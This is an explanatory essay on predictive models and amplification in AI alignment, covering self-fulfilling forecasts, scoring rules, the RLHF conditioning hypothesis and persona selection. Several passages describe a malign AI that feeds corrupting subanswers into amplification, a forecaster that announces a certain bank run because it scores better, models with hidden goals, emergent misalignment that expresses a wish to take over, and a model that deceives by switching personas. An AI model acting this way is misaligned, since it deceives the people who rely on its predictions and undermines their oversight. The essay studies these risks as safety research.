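Say the task is to add eight numbers: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. H cuts the list in half, asks the model for the sum of each half, and adds the two replies. When a list contains a single number, H reads it off. There is only one fixed point, the model that gets every sum right. Any fixed point must be right about single numbers, because H answers those without help. It must then be right about pairs, because H adds two correct numbers, and the same reasoning extends to lists of four and eight.

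With perfect imitation, training reaches this fixed point from any starting model. If M(0) overstates every sum by 100, it answers 131 for the eight numbers. The next three models answer 231, 431 and 831, because H adds up more wrong subanswers each time. But H answers correctly for single numbers, and each round of training extends the correct answers to longer lists. M(4) and every later model correctly answer 31 for the full list.

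Suppose H is asked "Is this plan safe?" but doesn't feel qualified to judge, so H asks the model "Would a careful reader call it safe?" and repeats the reply. When that second question comes up for training, H reasons that a careful reader would call the plan safe if it is safe, so H asks the model the first question and repeats the reply. Neither question is smaller than the other. If the model answers yes to both, H answers yes to both, and the same goes for no. Both pairs of answers are fixed points, and the contents of the plan don't affect which one the training reaches. If M(0) answers yes to one question and no to the other, the answers swap every round and never settle.

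Parallel runs don't create this loop, because no model reads or learns from the answers. People can still create one outside the model by acting on what they read. For example, if funders drop a line of research because a predicted paper reports that it fails, it will fail.

### The case for predicting the end result

Hubinger and colleagues defend imitative amplification against their own objection. Suppose the model works out that it is part of an amplification procedure and predicts what the whole procedure will eventually produce. The people running the procedure were going to get that result anyway. Predicting it should therefore be no worse than carrying out the procedure, so whether the prediction is safe depends only on whether amplification is safe.

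On this view, self-prediction might even help. In the first round, a model that predicted the result of the training on sums would give 9 and 22 for the two halves of the list and 31 for the whole. H would add 9 and 22, get 31, and have nothing to correct. The training would skip three rounds of increasingly wrong answers and arrive at the same model.

This is a good argument for anyone who already trusts amplification, but it assumes that the model predicts the right procedure and that the procedure has a definite result. Hubinger and colleagues question both assumptions.

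### How one bad prediction spreads

The model might predict something other than the result of amplification, such as a malign AI that only pretends to take part in it. Hubinger and colleagues make the untested argument that this happening in any round could corrupt the whole process, because every other model that tries to predict the result would then have to predict the malign AI as well.

Bad answers could spread quickly through the training data alone. Suppose H reads ten subanswers for each question, a single bad one is enough to spoil H's answer, and each new model produces bad answers at the rate they appear in its training data. If one subanswer in 1,000 is bad at the start, the share of bad answers rises to 1 per cent after one round, 10 per cent after two, 63 per cent after three and almost 100 per cent after four.

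If H catches 95 per cent of the bad subanswers, the share roughly halves each round instead. With ten subanswers per question, H has to catch more than 90 per cent for the share to fall. With 100, H would have to catch more than 99 per cent. Dividing a question more finely makes each piece easier to check but requires more reliable checking. A malign AI would also try to write answers that H can't recognise as bad.

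A prediction of corruption could be self-fulfilling. A model that predicts a malign AI will end up in control would write subanswers as that AI would, which makes that outcome more likely. The defence of amplification fails for this model, but it works for one that predicts people will stay in control, because that model would write subanswers as people would.

### Does strict decomposition help?

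The other difficulty is that predicting the result early can change it. In the plan example, an early model that predicts the procedure will end in "yes" gives H that answer, and H passes it on to the next model. The procedure then has no single result that people "were going to get anyway".

Hubinger and colleagues think careful people could avoid this in theory. If every subquestion is strictly smaller than the question it came from, with no loops and no endless deferrals, the limit of imitative amplification should have only one fixed point. But real training stops after a finite number of rounds, and people may not always be able to divide a question into strictly smaller ones. They conclude that the fixed point training reaches could then depend on how the early models make their predictions.

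If a team stopped after three rounds, it would get 831 for the sum, which is worse than the untrained model's 131. The decomposition is strict and has a single fixed point, but the answer after three rounds still depends on M(0)'s mistake. More rounds easily fix this, since M(20) could handle a list of more than 500,000 numbers.

For the plan, a team could enforce strictness by giving each subquestion a smaller budget than the question above it and requiring H to answer without help once the budget reaches zero. This removes the loop and makes the answer unique. But if H keeps asking the same two questions, H's unaided opinion is passed up through every level, and dividing the question adds nothing. The network's answers also have to depend on the budget, because the loop returns if the network gives the same answer for a budget of ten as for nine.

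Imperfect humans don't always create several fixed points, either. Suppose H reads the plan and, without help, would call it safe 60 per cent of the time. H relies on this reading in a tenth of cases and otherwise repeats the model's answer. If the model says "safe" with probability p, H says "safe" with probability:

f(p) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × p

The only fixed point is 0.6, even though H still asks the model a question that leads straight back to the original. More generally, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one fixed point whenever a change in the prediction changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction of that change, where the fraction is less than 1 (here it is 0.9). But the early models lose their influence slowly. After ten rounds, a model that started at 0.9 has fallen to 0.70, and one that started at 0.1 has risen only to 0.43.

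A different H might say "safe" whenever the model gives "safe" a probability above one half. Yes and no would then both be fixed points again. So whether a loop does harm depends on how much H's answers rely on evidence from outside the loop. Strict decomposition reliably brings in such evidence only if H can judge the smallest questions well.

### A score for making yourself right

So far, the early models have chosen between fixed points by accident. A model might also choose one because it is easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical training data don't settle whether a model would do this. The model's predictions never influenced those data, so training neither rewarded nor penalized taking that influence into account.

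Researchers study this problem with scoring rules, which award points to forecasts once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. The standard language-model training objective corresponds to one proper rule, the logarithmic score. But a proper rule guarantees honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld wrote about this problem in 2022. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out how far the best-scoring forecast can be from an honest one.

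In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, which is proper, a forecast p has the following expected score when the actual probability is q:

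S(p, q) = 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)²

The table compares the three honest forecasts with a dishonest one.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Announcing that a bank run is certain scores higher than any other forecast. It slightly overstates the danger, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easier to predict. An AI that maximised this score would very probably cause a run, although if it had announced a 10 per cent chance, the chance would have been exactly 10 per cent.

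The same thing can happen in amplification even when there is only one fixed point. With the H who repeats the model's answer nine times out of ten, the honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.52. A forecast that the plan is certainly safe makes H say "safe" 96 per cent of the time and has an expected score of 0.92.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But that rule penalises a small error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained this way might be much less accurate where the penalty is small. When there are several fixed points, the rule still favours one of the extreme ones.

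With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A written answer has far more than three possible outcomes, so a better scoring rule alone probably won't fix this problem for amplification. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but for yes-or-no forecasts in a model that also includes audits.

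Ordinary training is less worrying than these results suggest, because it doesn't have to reward a model for influencing outcomes. Suppose each new forecast matches the outcome that the previous forecast led to, so that p(t+1) = f(p(t)). This repeated retraining has the same form as amplification. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer than training a model to maximise its score while accounting for its influence, because the process doesn't favour forecasts that make the world more predictable. But the result can still depend on the starting forecast, which is a poor reason to call a plan safe. In the bank example, starting at 0.55 leads to 0.1, while starting at 0.65 leads to 0.9.

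A model could nevertheless learn to use its influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this might happen. The model might search internally for the prediction with the best expected score. Developers or markets might select whichever models predict best. A model trained only on historical data might start to account for its influence once deployed. Or developers might build powerful models with something other than gradient-based training. A team using amplification could easily make the mistake of selecting for influence. If it tried several models as H's assistant and kept the one that best predicted H's answers, it would favour a model that made H more predictable.

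### Making two predictors compete

If users ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take, the forecast can't influence the outcome through their choice of action, but the model can influence which action they choose. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. If the model reports the true probabilities, the user picks the first action and the model's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the model reports that the first action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the user picks the second. Its outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score improves to −0.56.

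Hudson proposes using two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the other's. Steering the user towards a predictable action makes the task easier for both, so neither gains from it. A predictor gains only by being more accurate than the other. Hudson proves that with suitable rules for combining the forecasts, the user picks the best action at every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so honesty is unlikely to arise by default.

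In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition kept models from learning to steer the user and reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, competition reduced steering faster than retraining the model in a setting where it had no influence.

For amplification, a team could have two predictors answer every subquestion and score them against each other. However, Hudson's proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and the list of actions has to cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. If a professor choosing lunch lists restaurants but not dishes, a predictor can still influence which dish the professor orders. Listing everything H might do after reading a subanswer would be much harder.

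### Predictors that ignore their influence

Hubinger and colleagues would like a consequence-blind predictor, one whose predictions don't depend on how they might affect their own chances of coming true. They aren't sure ordinary training would produce one, and the idea is hard even to define. A prediction can affect the world by influencing the people who read it or other AIs that anticipate it, or by changing which questions people ask next.

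One suggestion is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. People could commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, then ask the model to predict what happens in a case where it does. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads the answer is no longer in that situation, so the forecast may not describe their world. The problem is more basic for amplification, because a subanswer can't help H unless H reads it.

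Another approach is the "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledged that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues moves this choice out of the predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset. Its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on those effects either.

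A separate program then decides what to release. It looks for a probability that the predictor would still give if someone announced it:

q = Q(y given x, and given that the system announces q)

Here Q is the predictor, y the statement and x the context. The predictor treats the announcement as an action from outside, so it can forecast the effects of announcing q without taking q as evidence about the past. If several values of q work, the program picks one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the least predicted harm. If none works, it can release the value that comes closest.

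For the question "Is this plan safe?", such a program could show that "yes" and "no" would both be self-confirming answers. That would be clearly better than a model settling on one of them without anyone noticing, because people would know they need other evidence.

Bengio and colleagues also let developers record the effects of past answers and train a later predictor on those records, so their rules allow repeated rounds of training. But the rules would forbid a team from keeping whichever predictor had the best effect on H.

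One of their own examples shows that the protection against steering is incomplete. In it, a point moves left or right along a line at each step, and the announced forecast affects the direction. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer the point to a chosen place on the right from both sides of the centre. It could still steer the point to the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

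Heitzig wants the system to report a set of probabilities so that it doesn't have to choose between fixed points. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each come true if announced. The system works out the chance of success if it gives no answer, then the chance if it announces that value, and so on, adding each result to the set until it finds nothing new. If the chance without an answer is 40 per cent, the set includes 10 per cent but not 80 or 90. A broader version of the rule reports everything from 10 to 90 per cent.

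Both versions are fixed in advance, so the model has nothing to choose, but the narrower one depends heavily on what would happen without an answer. If H repeats the model's probability that the plan is safe, and would have said 60 per cent unaided, the narrower rule gives exactly 60 per cent. As with the budget, the answer is unique but adds nothing to what H already thought.

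## Whether today's models are predictors in the required sense

The objections to chained runs and to training on outputs assume that the model predicts what would actually be observed next. Pretraining on ordinary text plausibly produces such a model. But developers then train it to be an assistant, often with long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and nobody knows how much the resulting model still predicts in this way.

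Hubinger and colleagues thought the premise fairly safe for pretraining alone. They worried mainly that training might favour a deceptive model if its hidden goal were much simpler than the intended one. A hidden goal is unlikely to be much simpler than "predict the next word", which takes very little extra to specify in a model that already understands the world, whereas "satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that knows a lot about people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger wrote that pretrained models had stayed predictors as they grew, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophe from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

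### A reward as a conditional

The 2023 paper uses the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that models remain predictors after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under this hypothesis, RLHF produces a predictive model that implements one particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than an agent. A prompt conditions the model on observing an exact text, whereas a reward can express a looser condition, such as observing some text that a careful reader would find helpful.

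The best theoretical support comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its pretrained version. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over texts the new model writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each text has become. If p is the pretrained model, q the new one, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training maximises:

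average reward under q − β × KL(q, p)

The best possible q is:

q*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be written as β log Z − β × KL(q, q*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so q* maximizes the objective.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a probability, which makes the formula an ordinary Bayesian update when β is 1. If people think one text has a 90 per cent chance of meeting some criterion and another has a 9 per cent chance, training then multiplies the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's by ten.

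If real training worked like this, the earlier calculations of simulation risk would still apply. Suppose people meet a condition 1 per cent of the time, a malign AI always meets it, and the prior probability of a natural world is 0.99. The reward is 1 for a text that meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

| Penalty strength β | Texts that meet the condition | Texts from a natural world |
|---|---|---|
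| Before training | 2% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 50% |

A weak penalty gives 50 per cent, the same as Lucassen and Hubinger's formula gives for a prompt. A stronger penalty is safer only because the model meets the condition less often.

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which conditional they have selected. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". As with distillation, the training signal is the same for these two authors if they write the same answers.

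Hubinger and colleagues called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and described two ways it could fail. Training might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent, then remove everything except the part that pursues goals, because the model no longer needs to predict anyone else. The right conditional might also be too complicated, because a trained model has to store it in its weights instead of reading it from a prompt. A simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward might take less space. They thought that mixing pretraining text into the later training, or using a KL penalty, would make the first failure less likely.

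### Weak penalties and narrow outputs

With no penalty, the best model under the 2022 analysis writes only the highest-scoring text, however likely other good texts were before. This is very different from a prediction. Several developers of reasoning models have removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, drops it on the grounds that training for long reasoning moves the model far from its starting point anyway. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several others that did the same, along with two that kept the penalty and still reported large gains. One team found that the penalty held the model so close to the original that progress stalled.

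*Scaling Up RL* (2025) took a middle course, keeping a penalty but periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with a more recent one. If every stage reached its optimum, ten stages with a β of 1 would multiply the pretrained probabilities by exp(10 × r), the same as a single stage with a β of 0.1. In the table above, that would lower the chance of a natural world from 97 to 50 per cent, even though β would be 1 at every stage.

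However, reinforcement learning may keep a model close to the original even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that when a task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to settle on ones close to the original model, while training on fixed examples can end up arbitrarily far from it. Distillation trains on fixed examples, so it may preserve less of the predictor than reinforcement learning does.

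Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that real training departs from the Bayesian result. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum itself often has little variety. With a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a perfect Bayesian update on such extreme evidence would produce them too.

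The remedy adds reward to good answers that the pretrained model considered unlikely, so that all good answers become about equally common. This is useful for variety, but it deliberately discards the pretrained model's prior. In a model meant to predict people, it could make text that only a strange author would write as common as text that people often write.

### Skills that pretraining did not supply

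If reinforcement learning only selects a conditional, the pretrained model should already be able to produce the improved answers, at least occasionally, and often it can. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the gains from reinforcement learning on several tests without further training, by sampling in a way that favours texts to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability.

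Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that this method did not work on harder problems. They used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the original's. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the original model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent.

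An opening word that improves everything after it works much like a prompt, which fits the conditioning hypothesis. The later substitutions are harder to interpret because they could either express a conditional such as "a careful mathematician is writing" or be good decisions that the original model didn't know how to make. The trained model had also become very uniform, with about 3 different openings in 16 answers, compared with nearly 16 for the original. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4 per cent.

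In other experiments, training produced abilities that the original model didn't seem to have. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed every puzzle in an artificial family, with 128 attempts at each, but solved them all after training in stages. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue built small models from scratch so that the researchers would know exactly what pretraining had covered. The models first learned arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning made single attempts at such problems more reliable, but never increased the share the models could solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models knew, raised the share of harder problems they could solve by up to 42 per cent.

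Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both results are right because the effect depends on the starting model. If the model already produces full solutions occasionally, training makes them common. If it can do every step but never combines them, training may have no full solutions to reward. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to learn to combine them until a few worked examples made full solutions possible.

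None of this refutes the hypothesis on its own. A solution that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing would almost certainly not appear in 128 attempts, yet a strong enough update could make it near certain. And if training adds a skill, the result may be a better predictor, since a model has to do mathematics to predict what a mathematician will write. The argument about amplification depends more on whether training gives the model goals of its own, and experiments on skill provide little evidence about that.

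### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, is the fullest recent defence of something like the conditioning hypothesis. It argues that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mostly interact.

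The most striking evidence for the persona account comes from narrow training that changes a model's behavior well beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Training on old-fashioned names for birds can lead a model to say that the United States has 38 states. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write it.

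A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant would slip in insecure code half the time, while an ordinary one would do so by mistake 1 per cent of the time. One example of insecure code then raises that 1 per cent chance to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would be equally likely to write it, and the chance would stay at 1 per cent. Real models behave roughly this way. When researchers added such a request to the same training examples, the model no longer became broadly misaligned.

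Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. One found a pattern of activity that controls this kind of misalignment in GPT-4o and also appears when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), from outside Anthropic, found that pretrained models represent emotion in text as clearly as assistant models do, so assistant training reshapes these representations rather than creating them.

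Marks and colleagues nevertheless think that "fine-tuning = conditioning" is too strong, partly because of a coin-flip test. In the prompt, the user describes a coin flip that decides which of two tasks the assistant will do, and the text stops just before the result, still in the user's turn. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions, it systematically favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the pretrained model it came from typically stayed near even odds.

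A good predictor should assign equal probability to heads and tails when a fair coin is tossed. If the Assistant's preferences can shift a model's prediction of a coin toss, they might also shift its forecast of what a group of researchers would discover, even when the prompt never mentions an assistant. The paper offers several explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. The model may also have learned to predict that stories will turn out the way the Assistant would like. Only the first explanation would mean that training had created an agent outside the Assistant character.

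Other observations suggest that much of the predictor remains after later training. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming file and completed the file. In one comparison, fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features were specific to the model that had gone through later training. But such features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, and even a small number of new features could matter a lot.

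Goals can also arise without any character holding them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, Bob is honest, so someone who examined only the characters would find no deception, even though the system as a whole deceives.

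More reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate, since networks trained from scratch to play chess or Go pursue goals without having learned any characters in pretraining. Marks and colleagues did not see this happen during 2025, when developers greatly increased this training. But *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks with checkable answers respond less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained in other ways. A prompt that describes a patient human researcher may therefore affect such a model less than the 2023 proposal requires.

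### What follows for amplification

If the conditioning hypothesis holds, an assistant trained to speak as an AI is already predicting an AI. Hubinger and colleagues advised against such training for this reason. The model would assign a probability near one to an AI author before amplification begins, so distillation could add hardly anything to the simulation risk by raising that probability. The risk would then depend mainly on which AI the model predicts.

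An exceptionally good answer would be weaker evidence of a malign author if ordinary AIs often wrote such answers. In the earlier distillation example, the chance of a malign author reached 9 per cent because people and ordinary AIs rarely wrote them. If ordinary AIs wrote them half the time, that chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Similarly, a striking result from a team of research agents is less suspicious once such results are common.

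Hubinger's 2025 essay gives a reason to expect the opposite trend. A model can play a fictional AI or its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and either character might be aligned or misaligned. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement learning selects against that character. As models improve, the same training starts to favour it, and a misaligned version would be much better at hiding its misalignment. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the superintelligent character and each round of amplification doubles its odds, they reach about 10 to 1 in its favour after ten rounds. A commenter on the essay doubted this, because pretraining data contain no real superintelligent behaviour to copy and a model's guesses at it would probably be incoherent.

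If the hypothesis is false, the stated objection to amplification no longer applies. Reading or training on AI-written answers should not make a model more likely to predict a malign AI if the model doesn't infer who wrote them. But errors can still build up from one round to the next, and a model with a hidden goal could still deliberately give H bad subanswers.

Separate runs would offer less protection if the model had its own goal, because it would have that goal in every run, whatever the conditional. Hubinger and colleagues point out that careful conditioning gives no protection against such a model, and that this would be a problem for everyone who uses RLHF.

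A team could avoid the uncertainty by using a pretrained model without later training, but its research would probably be worse. In the AIME experiment, the original model solved only about half as many problems per attempt. The likely drop in quality is one reason few researchers took up the 2023 programme.

### How the programme fared

About a year after the paper came out, Rubi Hudson wrote that reactions had been mostly positive, but that people had discussed it little and its ideas had largely failed to catch on. Even its authors had mostly moved to other areas. Hudson partly blamed the paper's length, since it tried both to establish a field and to make a new proposal within it.

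Hudson argues that the work is worth continuing even if no one adopts the whole proposal. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences must be able to predict them, so it contains something like a predictive model. Manipulated observations and self-fulfilling forecasts could therefore cause problems however people use powerful models. Hudson also thought training a pure predictor was the easiest way to avoid deception, because its goal is simple and each prediction can be scored separately, so the predictor gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy on one prediction to influence the next.

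A critic replied that the proposal wastes ability. If a fully trained model could make safety research ten times as fast, a team that insisted on pure prediction might have to wait for a larger, riskier model two generations later to get the same help. Hudson answered that the larger models were coming anyway. The critic did like the programme's idea that models may generalise as if by conditioning even after reinforcement learning, and that developers could adjust training to take advantage of this. That part of the programme has fared best since, and Marks and colleagues list the 2023 paper among the sources of their persona account.

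In the November 2025 essay, Hubinger still thought that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character the pretrained model already contains, and that this largely described current models. He expected this to change if developers train models heavily on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, because such training rewards gathering resources and influence. Two years earlier he had put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25 per cent, the highest of his three estimates, and it was still the danger that concerned him most. He also supported using models to automate alignment research, but warned that people would first have to align the automated researcher, which might require solving some of the hard problems they wanted it to work on.
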